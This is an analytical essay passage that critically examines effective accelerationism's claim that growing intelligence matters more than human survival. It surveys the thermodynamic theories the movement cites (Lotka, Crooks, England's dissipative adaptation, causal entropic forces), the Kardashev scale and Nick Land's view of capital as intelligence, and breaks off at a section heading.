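# Effective accelerationism and the idea that growing intelligence matters more than human survival

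## What effective accelerationists claim, and the concepts needed to follow them

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement whose followers want technology, and artificial intelligence above all, to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in May 2022, when an account named Beff Jezos posted the launch tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. E/acc's followers want much of what other technology enthusiasts want, including light regulation, abundant energy, and free competition between AI companies.

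E/acc's reasons caused the alarm. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, a second pseudonymous poster, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of propositions that starts from the physics of heat and then treats capitalism as a form of intelligence. They wrote that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that capture ever more energy. They added that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", a substrate being the material in which a mind runs, such as neurons or silicon. Without context, that sounds like indifference to human survival. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* describes it as a plan for "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative".

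Four different groups use the word "accelerationism". The English philosopher Nick Land uses it for the idea that technology and markets form a single self-reinforcing process, techno-capital, which will leave humanity behind. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes him as saying "I have no interest in human liberation". Left-wing accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want to use the technology that capitalism built, especially automation, to move beyond capitalism. White-supremacist terrorists adopted the term in the 2010s for a strategy of murder and sabotage meant to bring society down and replace it with a white ethnostate. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the term in a manifesto. E/acc, the fourth group, shares only the word with that strategy. It does borrow from Land, whom the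 *Notes* credit with the idea of capitalism as intelligence, but it is much more cheerful than he is. Vincent Le, who has written a book on Land, argues in *The no-human future* (2026) that terrorists and technologists both treat accelerationism as a weapon for revolution, whereas Land saw something darker in it.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about e/acc quickly become confused when people don't separate three claims, each of which needs its own support. The trend claim is the factual claim that nature, or the market, tends towards more energy use, more complexity or more intelligence. The value claim is the moral claim that this growth is good and people should promote it. The priority claim, which is also moral and much stronger, is that this growth matters more than the survival of human beings, so people should choose growth if the two ever conflict.

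An energy analyst might expect the world to use more energy every decade for centuries, and think this a disaster because of its effect on the climate. She accepts the trend claim but rejects the value claim. Her colleague might make the same forecast and be delighted, because cheap energy lifts people out of poverty. He accepts both claims but rejects the priority claim, because he wants more energy for people's sake and would never sacrifice people to get it.

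Someone who values growth for what it does for people has a reason to stop when it starts to destroy them, but someone who values growth for its own sake would need some other reason to stop. Jezos has sometimes sounded as if he values growth for its own sake. Mother Jones quotes a post in which he called giving money to charity a waste, arguing that a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does.

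The *Notes* moves from the trend claim to the value claim in a single sentence: one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge the adaptive principle at work in nature and also to "help its acceleration". It never states the priority claim outright. It does contain the line about biology and a prediction that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as they now look back on the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Someone who believes the priority claim could have written both, but so could someone who merely expects minds to run on silicon one day and sees no harm in it.

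A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* makes a fair logical point in the movement's defense, calling it disingenuous to infer that anyone who accepts e/acc's premises would be content with an AI that kills everyone. According to the commenter, Jezos does not expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about trust in markets, and whether competition alone will keep AI in line.

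The inference is indeed a bad one, but the reassurance is weaker than it looks. It is a forecast that growth and human survival will not conflict, which doesn't change which of the two is ranked higher. Counting consciousness doesn't settle the matter in humanity's favour either, since a world of machines might contain more of it than a world of people. To find out whether someone holds the priority claim, one has to ask what they think should happen if growth and human survival do conflict.

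### Free energy, entropy and dissipation

Effective accelerationists state their trend claim in terms from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. A car journey illustrates the three terms needed to understand it.

A full tank of petrol, together with the oxygen in the air, stores chemical energy. Most of it can do work, such as pushing pistons and turning wheels. The part of a system's energy that can do work is called its free energy, where "free" means available. When the engine burns the fuel, much of the energy escapes at once as heat through the exhaust and the radiator. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts the loss for fossil fuels in general at roughly two-thirds. The rest moves the car, but air resistance, tyres and brakes turn that energy into heat too. By the time the car is back in its garage, all the energy that left the tank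 has become heat in the surroundings. This conversion of free energy into waste heat is called dissipation.

None of the energy has disappeared, but it has spread out and can no longer power a car. Entropy measures that change by counting, on a logarithmic scale, the microscopic arrangements of atoms and energy that fit what an observer sees. The energy in a few litres of fuel can be arranged in vastly fewer ways when it is locked in chemical bonds than when it is spread over the molecules of a whole street. This is also why the process never runs backwards. The conservation of energy would allow the warmth to gather and rebuild the petrol, but the arrangements that lead there are such a tiny share of the total that no one will ever see it happen.

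If someone instead pours the petrol on the ground and sets fire to it, the free energy is used up just as completely and entropy rises by about as much, but nobody travels anywhere. So a large amount of dissipation is no evidence that anything clever or useful has happened. Jezos and bayeslord hold that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy, and that intelligence arises as one of matter's ways of doing this. "Favors" here means "makes more probable" and doesn't imply that those futures are better. Even if the claim is true, they still have to explain why those futures should contain minds, since fires also turn free energy into entropy.

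### The Kardashev scale

Verdon describes the movement's aim as a climb up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they use. The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, for astronomers who wanted to know what kinds of civilization they might detect from Earth. It had three types with enormous gaps between them. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimal steps, which amount to this formula:

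K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the civilization's power use in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to get P, which is 6 for a million watts. Every tenfold rise in power use adds 0.1 to K.

| Type | What the civilization commands | Kardashev's figure, 1964 | Sagan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the energy resources of its planet | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W |
| II | the output of its star | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W |
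| III | the output of its galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W |

The formula can also give ratings of zero and below. *Starry Messages* (2010) points out that a town of 10,000 people, each producing 100 watts of body heat and effort, is exactly Type 0, and that several thousand fleas are Type −I.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives an average power of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so humanity's K is (13.28 − 6) / 10 ≈ 0.73. The International Energy Agency has a higher figure of 655 exajoules, reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). That is 2.1 × 10¹³ watts, but K is still 0.73 because it depends on the logarithm of power, which barely changes.

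Changing the definitions would affect humanity's Kardashev rating more than better data would. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, get 0.67 from almost the same power, because they tie Type II to the sun's actual output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts instead of the round 10²⁶. They report published values from 0.55 to 0.76. Sagan set the threshold for Type I 2,500 times higher than Kardashev had, and Kardashev's threshold was close to the power humanity was already using in 1964. By Kardashev's original definition, we have therefore been a Type I civilization for some sixty years.

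Moving from 0.73 to 1 on the scale would take about 500 times as much power. How long that would take depends almost entirely on the shape of the growth curve. Energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and if it kept compounding at that rate, humanity would reach Type I in about 370 years. Vidal and colleagues, who extend the trend since 1975, put the date around the year 2500. According to Carbon Brief, the 2025 increase amounted to 10 exajoules. If supply instead rose by that fixed amount each year, reaching Type I would take over 31,000 years. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, forecast growth much closer to a straight line. They expect K to reach only 0.7474 by 2060 and warn that on the present course Type I may be millennia away. The scale is perhaps most useful to a movement that wants acceleration because it shows how little steady growth achieves.

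The scale's origins give no reason to think K is worth maximizing. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, stresses that it was a practical guide to what a search might find, with no deep theory of intelligence behind it. Its great merit is that it tracks how easy a civilization is to detect. Wasted energy raises the score as much as useful energy does. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one, according to the Energy Institute review, so a world that switched to electric cars and drove exactly as far as before would score lower. In practice its score may well not fall, because people who save energy in one place tend to use more of it overall, an effect that Vidal and colleagues trace to the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons. They also describe a rival ranking by the cosmologist John Barrow, which grades civilizations by how small a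 thing they can manipulate, from buildings down through genes and atoms to elementary particles. Choosing to rank civilizations by watts instead already assumes a view of what progress consists of.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanism usually means using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, whether by extending life, improving memory or copying a mind into a computer. The *Notes* use the word more narrowly, for improvement that keeps the human form as its starting point. Jezos and bayeslord don't object to such improvement, but they call an exclusive focus on it "awfully anthropocentric" and think that loyalty to the human form would hold back the growth of intelligence. Their word for going further is "post-humanist". They say that consciousness and intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to spread to the stars, and that people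 should work directly on the technology for the move. They attribute this position to "parts of e/acc", including Jezos, not to the whole movement.

Accelerationists don't use either word consistently. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Jezos mentions having had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", as if the two were the same. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a sympathizer, presents e/acc as a continuation of the extropian mailing lists, where an earlier generation of transhumanists discussed mind uploading, biotechnology and the settlement of space.

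That history makes the contrast in the *Notes* look odd at first, because a transhumanist who hopes to upload her own mind is no more attached to neurons than Jezos is. She does care, however, that she and other people now living survive the change as themselves. A post-humanist in Jezos's sense may want that too, but the position requires only that intelligence survives, and the *Notes* do not specify whose.

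## Physical theories of life, intelligence and energy use, 1922 to 2018

The trend claim is a century older than e/acc. In 1922 the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things. He started from an idea of Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who tied entropy to the counting of microscopic arrangements. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* quotes an 1886 passage in which Boltzmann wrote that animals struggle for low entropy, meaning energy that can still do work. They do not struggle for raw materials or for energy in general, he wrote, because raw materials are abundant and every warm object holds plenty of energy.

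### Lotka's principle

Species that capture more usable energy than their rivals, and use it to survive and reproduce, come to outnumber them. Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* that this at first only changes which organisms get the energy. A tall plant that shades its neighbours takes sunlight they would have used, so the total captured stays much the same. But a lichen that can live on bare rock captures sunlight that no other organism was using. Natural selection preserves the lichen, and the total flow of energy through living things rises.

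Life can also increase the flow of energy without adding mass, by growing and dying faster. Lotka used American farming as an example. Its crops yielded about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and took two harvests a year, the same land would feed 210 million. Twice as much energy would pass through people and their food plants, though the fields would hold no more wheat on an average day.

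Lotka summed this up as a tendency of selection to push the total flow of energy through living things as high as the constraints on them allow. If some source of energy is still going to waste and there is spare matter to build bodies from, organisms that can tap that energy should spread, and total energy use should rise. But when life already uses all the energy it can get, the total cannot rise, and the advantage passes to the species that use energy most economically.

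Lotka acknowledged that selection can only choose among the variants that arise, and that little was known about what produces them. He thought suitable variants would probably appear sooner or later because the number of possible organisms is so large. He also didn't specify what counts as a constraint, which is a serious gap because a maximum subject to unspecified constraints is very hard to refute. If a forest uses less energy than it might, a defender of the principle can always attribute the shortfall to some constraint.

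Bettencourt is more confident, writing in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics guarantees that organisms need usable energy, but not that the organism that harvests the most energy leaves the most offspring. A plant short of nitrogen may gain nothing from extra leaves, and a predator can burn more energy in a long chase than its prey provides. Lotka's wording is safer because he gives the advantage to organisms that direct energy towards preserving their species, and he requires spare matter as well as spare energy.

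A recent model lends him some support. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles*, modelled communities of species that recycle a fixed stock of nutrients, with each species greedily extracting energy for itself. Sufficiently diverse communities ended up extracting close to the maximum possible, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. This suggests that species acting greedily can bring a whole community near its maximum, though the model assumes the greed rather than explaining it.

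Lotka's principle concerns the maximum flow of usable energy. He doesn't mention intelligence, and his principle is less closely tied to entropy than it appears. *What did Lotka really say?* concludes that it becomes a principle of maximum entropy production only under additional, fairly strict conditions. *The Entropy of Entropy* notes that his papers from that period tend to ignore dissipation altogether. Later writers have made the connection to entropy anyway. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* quotes him as one of the forerunners of the view that energy flows drive the organization of life.

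Lotka did touch on dissipation in an addendum, after reading a book by a Professor Johnstone, who had concluded nearly the opposite, that life slows the growth of entropy. Plants store sunlight that would otherwise turn into heat at once. Lotka replied that the first animals in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation again, and he called for more research.

Lotka made a bolder claim about human beings. People had made matter circulate through living things in larger amounts and at a faster rate, and he thought that in doing so they had probably been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature". A hundred years later, Jezos and bayeslord urged people to do so deliberately.

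### Crooks's relation

The *Notes* cite a different kind of physics, which concerns the probability that a process runs in one direction rather than the other. It rests on a 1999 result by Gavin Crooks, then a chemist at Berkeley.

Suppose a piston compresses a gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat through. An experimenter who repeats this many times will find that the entropy produced varies a little, because the molecules never start in quite the same arrangement. She then does the reverse, starting with the compressed gas and pulling the piston out at the same speed. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, proved that the two sets of results obey a simple rule:

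P_F(+ω) / P_R(−ω) = e^ω

Here ω is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant, which makes it a plain number. P_F(+ω) is the probability that the forward process produces that much entropy, and P_R(−ω) is the probability that the reverse process removes the same amount. If ω is 10, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a compression that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times as probable as an expansion that removes 10 units.

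Ten units is a tiny amount. A 5-gram coin that falls one metre to the floor gives off about 0.05 joules of heat, or roughly 10¹⁹ units at room temperature. No one has seen the floor's heat gather and throw the coin back up because the odds against it are about e raised to the power of 10¹⁹ to one.

In a short proof, Crooks assumed that any path the molecules can follow is more probable than the same path run backwards, by a factor that depends only on the heat released along the way. Once he allowed for the probabilities of the starting and finishing arrangements, that factor became e^ω for every path. Adding up all the paths with the same ω leaves the factor unchanged. The result was valuable because it holds however violently the piston moves, while most earlier formulas held only close to equilibrium. It requires a surrounding heat bath at constant temperature, and a process that begins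 and ends either in equilibrium or in the same kind of steady state.

Crooks's relation compares a process only with its own reverse. The fallen coin will almost certainly not jump back up, but the relation does not determine whether it was likely to fall, or to land on the floor rather than the sofa.

### England's bound for things that copy themselves

Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw that bacteria are irreversible in the same sense as falling coins. One bacterium often becomes two. Two never merge back into one and a puddle of broth. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the reasoning from exact arrangements of molecules to conditions that an observer could recognize, such as "one healthy bacterium" or "two healthy bacteria". He found that the total entropy produced in going from one condition to the other must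 be at least the logarithm of how much more probable the change is than its reversal. For something that copies itself, this becomes:

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g / δ)

Δs_tot is the average entropy produced in making one copy. It equals the heat released divided by the temperature, plus any change in the system's internal entropy. The growth rate g is how often each individual makes a copy. The decay rate δ is how often a copy reverts to exactly the ingredients it came from.

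England tried the formula on an RNA molecule that copies itself in a test tube. It doubles in about an hour, and RNA of this sort takes about four years to break down. The ratio of these times is roughly 35,000, and England used its logarithm, about 10.5, to calculate that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The real reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than it can release. England found this intriguing because other scientists had argued for other reasons that RNA came first in the history of life.

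The bound is the minimum heat a replicator must release to grow at a given rate. A replicator that releases more heat has, in England's phrase, the potential to grow faster, but the extra heat alone doesn't make it do so. The formula also doesn't favor complexity. A less durable replicator can grow at the same rate while releasing less heat, and England remarks that one way to succeed is to be simpler and quicker to fall apart.

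His best-known calculation concerns the gut bacterium *E. coli*. No one can compute the chance that a bacterium will turn back into the food it ate, so England looked for something more probable that he could estimate. He chose the chance that water spontaneously breaks all of the roughly 1.6 billion links that hold the cell's proteins together, each of which would normally last about 600 years. He doubled the logarithm of that probability to allow for the difficulty of stopping the other cell from growing, and got a minimum of about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ units of entropy per division, or 42 units per link. The heat a bacterium gives off in its 20-minute cycle is about 220 units per link, so England concluded that *E. coli* produces less than six times the physical minimum.

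This made bacteria look very close to the limit, but the figure depends heavily on the modelling. In the version that England posted in 2012, the minimum was 75 units per link, and the bacterium produced less than three times that. The figures differ because he changed how he modelled a growing cell's disintegration. England also acknowledged that thermodynamics may not be what limits the bacterium's growth. His bound would perhaps allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while producing the same heat, if its protein-making machinery could keep up.

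Kolchinsky (2024) makes a more damaging objection in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. He accepts the general inequality but denies that it can yield a rule about growth and death. England's δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to its original ingredients. Copies can revert at a steady rate per individual only if they can do so without help from others. But physics links every reaction to its reverse. If copies disappear mainly by reverting alone, they must also appear mainly by forming alone, with no parent present, which means they aren't copying themselves.

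Real organisms avoid this contradiction because they die in a different way. When an *E. coli* cell dies, it leaves a corpse rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. This happens with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. When Kolchinsky puts that death rate into the formula, the minimum is 7.6 units of entropy, less than the cell produces by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its fuel. The bacterium actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units, more than 40 billion times the minimum, so the limit does not help explain how bacteria live.

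Kolchinsky also disputes the RNA example. England assumed that RNA reverts to its ingredients more slowly than water breaks it down. But when one by-product of the copying is plentiful, chemists have seen reversion take as little as a minute per unit of the chain, compared with about four years for breakdown by water. Kolchinsky's argument seems to me to refute the popular reading that the heat an organism gives off sets its maximum rate of growth. It doesn't challenge the more general point that irreversible changes produce entropy.

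### Dissipative adaptation, term by term

England's next step was more ambitious, and it is the one the *Notes* rely on. Instead of comparing a change with its reverse, he and two colleagues compared two different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter in contact with a heat bath while some outside force does work on it, as when light falls on a pool of chemicals or someone shakes a tray of beads. If the matter could end up in either of two conditions, A or B, which is more likely? In simplified notation, their answer is:

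ln(P_A / P_B) = −ΔD + ln(R_A / R_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P_A and P_B are the probabilities of ending in A or B after a given time, and Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. If the right-hand side is positive, A is more probable than B.

D is an outcome's distance from thermal equilibrium, the state the matter would settle into if the outside force stopped. The minus sign gives outcomes nearer equilibrium an advantage, which reflects the tendency of things to run down. In an earlier draft posted in 2014, Perunov and colleagues had used a term for the number of microscopic arrangements instead of D, and that term gave disorder an advantage.

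R is the probability of going back to the starting point when the motions and the outside force run in reverse. A higher R favors an outcome, even though it also means the outcome is easier to leave, because R mostly measures how easy the outcome is to reach. A low energy barrier makes a chemical reaction easier in both directions, as a low mountain pass does for a journey.

Ψ, the term that gives dissipative adaptation its name, is the average dissipation on the way to the outcome. Matter can dissipate more by absorbing more work from outside, and how much it absorbs depends on how its particles are arranged. Some arrangements respond strongly to a particular outside force and others hardly at all, just as a swing goes higher when the pushes match its own rhythm. All else being equal, under the formula, outcomes are more likely when matter reaches them by passing through the responsive arrangements.

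Φ is a penalty for unreliable dissipation. Suppose every route to A dissipates exactly 5 units, while half the routes to B dissipate 20 and the other half nothing. B dissipates 10 on average, twice as much as A. But the formula averages exponentials, which gives the most weight to the routes that dissipate least, so B's penalty is 9.3 and its net score is 0.7. A has no penalty and scores 5. With the other terms equal, A is about 74 times as probable as B.

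High dissipation decides the outcome only when everything else is equal, because nothing in the formula keeps the other terms small. If A dissipates 10 units more than B, just as reliably, that alone makes A 22,000 times as probable. But if a high barrier also makes A's return probability lower than B's by a factor of e³⁰, the total becomes 10 − 30 = −20, and B is almost 500 million times as probable as A.

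Perunov and colleagues built an example, which they call a contrivance, in which the other factors do cancel. They imagined a particle in the middle of three positions, with equal barriers to its left and right. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand barrier and position together, so that a particle on either side always faces the same climb to get back. With a barrier of 20 units, the particle is 22,000 times as likely to jump left as right at the best moment of the cycle, and such a jump gives off 10 units of entropy as heat. Averaged over the whole cycle, the particle is still about 2,800 times as likely to jump left. The effect is real and can be large, but they had to arrange the system to isolate it.

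In most real cases nobody knows the other terms. Finding R requires knowing how probable every relevant change is, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the formula. The 2014 draft acknowledges that one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens". It tries to avoid the problem by comparing outcomes that are equally easy to reach and equally ordered, and asking which is most likely. This helps explain why some structures form and not others, but it doesn't predict what a given piece of matter will do.

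A critical post on LessWrong, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts the derivation and applies it to a tree and its soil, sealed off so that only light and heat can pass in and out. The leaves turn sunlight into sugar, the tree burns the sugar, and nearly all the energy leaves as heat. Without the tree, the sun would warm the soil and the energy would still leave as heat. The dissipation terms are therefore nearly the same with or without the tree, while a rotted tree is much closer to equilibrium than a living one. So the formula gives no reason to expect the tree to last. The estimate is rough, since leaves and soil don't reflect exactly the same share of the light, but it shows that we can infer little about the presence of life from dissipation alone.

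Ψ also counts only the dissipation on the way to an outcome, and the outcome itself may dissipate much less. A structure can form during a burst of absorbed energy and then dissipate little for years. Jezos and bayeslord's argument depends on matter getting steadily better at capturing energy, but the formula requires only that matter captured energy in the past.

### Simulations and experiments

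In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) tested whether a complicated system driven from outside would find unusually responsive states. They simulated a mixture of chemicals whose possible reactions they chose at random. The environment could drive the mixture strongly only at a few rare combinations of concentrations, which the mixture would seldom have reached by chance. Over long runs, the simulated mixtures nevertheless drifted towards states that were finely tuned to the environment and pushed its driving force to an extreme. None of the chemicals reproduced, so natural selection can't have been responsible.

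In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017), Kachman, Owen and England simulated jostling particles that could react with one another while a force pushed them back and forth at a regular rhythm. The particles formed structures whose natural rhythm matched that of the force. These structures absorbed more work than others, and the extra work helped keep them stable. This is close to what the theory of dissipative adaptation suggests, and results like it make the theory attractive.

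But the effect can also go the other way. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) cites a result by the same three physicists in which strong absorption of work pushed a system through an irreversible change, into states that absorbed less work than the earlier ones. This is consistent with the theory, which requires high absorption only in the system's history. Under the theory, the capacity to absorb energy can therefore rise or fall, depending on the system. The review calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" for a related reason. A path that absorbs work is more probable than its own reverse, but it may be less probable than a completely different path from the same starting point.

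*Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly leading to self-dividing fibrils* (2018), by te Brinke, Groen and colleagues, is the best-known laboratory work. They used FtsZ, a protein that links into filaments when supplied with the fuel molecule GTP, and placed it in tiny droplets without membranes, which controlled how much fuel reached it. The protein formed fibrils that grew mainly at their tips and stretched the droplets lengthwise until they split in two, which looked much like cell division.

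The paper is weaker evidence for England's theory than its title suggests. Its main ingredient, FtsZ, had already evolved over billions of years in bacteria, which use it to divide. Te Brinke and colleagues attributed the fibrils' growth and splitting to the diffusion of fuel and protein and to capillary forces, the surface effects that draw water up a thin tube. Their experiment shows that a supply of energy can sustain lifelike behaviour in something much simpler than a cell. To test the formula, they would also have had to show that the dividing fibrils formed instead of other possible structures because of the energy dissipated in forming them.

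Other research has examined whether living machinery works better when it dissipates more energy. Baiesi and Maes (2017) give three counterexamples in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. One is kinesin, a molecular motor that runs on ATP and carries cargo along fibres inside cells. In a model fitted to experimental data, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre. The motor dissipated more and more energy, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell.

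Their second example is a chemical oscillator that stands in for the body's daily clock. It was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation, and driving it harder made its cycle length more erratic. In the third, a model of how cells keep their senses adjusted to background conditions, greater dissipation did not in general bring greater precision. Baiesi and Maes attribute these results to features of a process that are unrelated to dissipation, such as the width of the channel between two states. A wider channel speeds up traffic equally in both directions.

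These examples are consistent with England's formula, because it also has a term for how easy a state is to reach. But they contradict the slogan that life gets better the more energy it dissipates. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021) describes simulated chemical networks that come under the opposite pressure, to use energy more efficiently, and suggests that something similar may have helped early biochemistry develop into life.

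### Causal entropic forces

This physics has little to do with intelligence, since a crystal can resonate with an outside force without thinking. *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, was the most direct attempt to derive intelligent behaviour from entropy.

Ordinary entropic forces are well established. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules can arrange themselves in far more ways when they are crumpled than when they are straight. Random jostling does the pulling, and the strength of the force is the temperature multiplied by how steeply entropy rises as the band shortens. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the form of that equation but replaced the present entropy with the entropy of possible futures:

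F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

S_c measures how many different paths the system could follow from its present state X during the next stretch of time, τ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which S_c rises most steeply, and the number T_c sets the strength of the force. A system that obeys the equation always moves towards states that leave more futures open.

They simulated several such systems, none of which was programmed to balance or cooperate. A particle in a box moved to the centre, because a particle near a wall has fewer places to go. A cart with a pole hanging from it moved back and forth until the pole swung upright, then kept it balanced, since an upright pole can quickly reach many other positions. In a test modelled on tool use by animals, a disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. In another test, two disks worked together to pull an object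 within reach.

These results from one short equation are impressive, but they don't describe anything that happens in nature by itself. Left alone, a real pole hangs down. The molecules in a rubber band produce its force by bumping into one another now, and no known mechanism would let the number of future paths push on a cart today. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that inanimate objects do not behave as the theory requires. They also doubted that it describes intelligent beings. An ape that can choose between a grape and a cucumber takes the grape rather than keeping its options open, and people who marry deliberately give up options.

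The second objection isn't fatal, because keeping options open is often sensible for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had already introduced a similar idea in 2005, called "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. The work of Wissner-Gross and Freer makes good sense as a recipe for designing such agents. Someone has to decide which parts of the system the force may act on, how far ahead to look and which futures count as different. A computer then has to simulate those futures accurately enough to compare them. The cart balances its pole because a program that has been given the laws of motion calculates where the cart should go.

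## Nick Land and capital as an intelligence, 1992 to 2017

Nick Land reached his own trend claim mostly by thinking about markets, and he hardly used physics. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, and in 1995 he and the theorist Sadie Plant founded an experimental group there, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. *Fanged Noumena* (2011), which collects his essays of those years, mixes philosophy with science fiction, computer jargon and deliberate shock, and it is often hard to tell which passages are arguments and which are there for effect. His core argument, which changed little between 1993 and 2017, is that capitalism is a runaway process that keeps improving its own means of growth, that this makes it a kind of intelligence, and that human beings are a stage it will pass through.

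### Feedback and runaway growth

The argument starts from cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of a process affects what the process does next. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room cools and off when the room warms up. This is negative feedback, which works against change and keeps a system near a fixed point. Positive feedback amplifies change. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the speaker plays the hum back louder, and the cycle repeats until the hum becomes a howl within a second or two.

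Engineers often treat positive feedback as a fault. In "Circuitries" (1992), Land quotes a writer on cybernetics who warned that, left unchecked, it destroys the system it occurs in. Land replies that this is true only of short-range runaway. The howl of audio feedback, for example, stops growing when the amplifier reaches its limit, because more noise does not improve the amplifier. In long-range runaway, growth also changes the system's design, so the system can pass the limit that would have stopped it. One of his examples is the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which are orderly patterns that form in matter while energy flows through it.

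Capital is Land's most important example. A mill owner buys a steam engine, which spins yarn more cheaply than hand workers can, and he spends the profit on more engines. His orders pay for the engine-makers to design better ones. Mines use the better engines to pump out water, which makes coal cheaper and lowers the cost of running the engines. Rival mills must buy engines too or close. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes commerce and industry stimulating each other in this way, and thinks this loop drives the modern world. Nobody has to intend the overall result, because each owner only needs to want to stay in business.

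A little mathematics shows how much Land is claiming. If capital K grows at a constant rate r, the growth is exponential, and at 5% a year it doubles every 14 years for as long as the rate holds. Long-range runaway requires the rate itself to rise as capital improves the means of making more capital. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to K:

dK/dt = aK², so K(t) = K₀ / (1 − aK₀t)

K₀ is the starting amount and a is a constant. If growth starts at 5% a year, the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5, the one after that takes 2.5, and K becomes infinite after 20 years.

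Land doesn't write down any such equation, but in "Meltdown", a 1994 talk, he lists historical thresholds that follow the same pattern: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so the series runs out in 2012, but nothing exceptional happened that year. World energy supply, growing at 1.7% a year, isn't following such a curve either. The list may have been partly theatre, so it would be unfair to judge Land only by it. But a loop that improves itself can still run into limits it can't change, and positive feedback alone doesn't determine how far it will go.

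### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

Land's account of what the loop does to society comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They argued that earlier societies held people in place with codes, such as rules about who may marry whom, who may own land or which families may practise a trade. Capitalism dissolves such codes, because anyone with the money can buy the land. They called this "deterritorialization", but thought that capitalism also constantly rebuilds what it dissolves, by propping up the family, the nation and the police. In a passage that accelerationists have quoted ever since, they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it, and leaned towards pushing further.

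Land translated this into cybernetics. He equated the codes with negative feedback, and the dissolving of them with positive feedback. States, families, religions and trade unions then all act like thermostats, and he grouped them together as the "human security system". This gave him a reason to treat a welfare state and a village elder as the same kind of thing, but it also led him to play down the rebuilding. Deleuze and Guattari saw one system that both dissolved codes and rebuilt them, whereas Land came to see capital as opposed to everything that restrains it.

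In his first essay on the subject, from 1988, Land had instead argued that capitalism itself did much of the restraining. It depended on poor workers but kept them at a distance behind borders, an arrangement he compared to apartheid. He looked to a revolution led by women to break it up.

### Why he calls capital an intelligence

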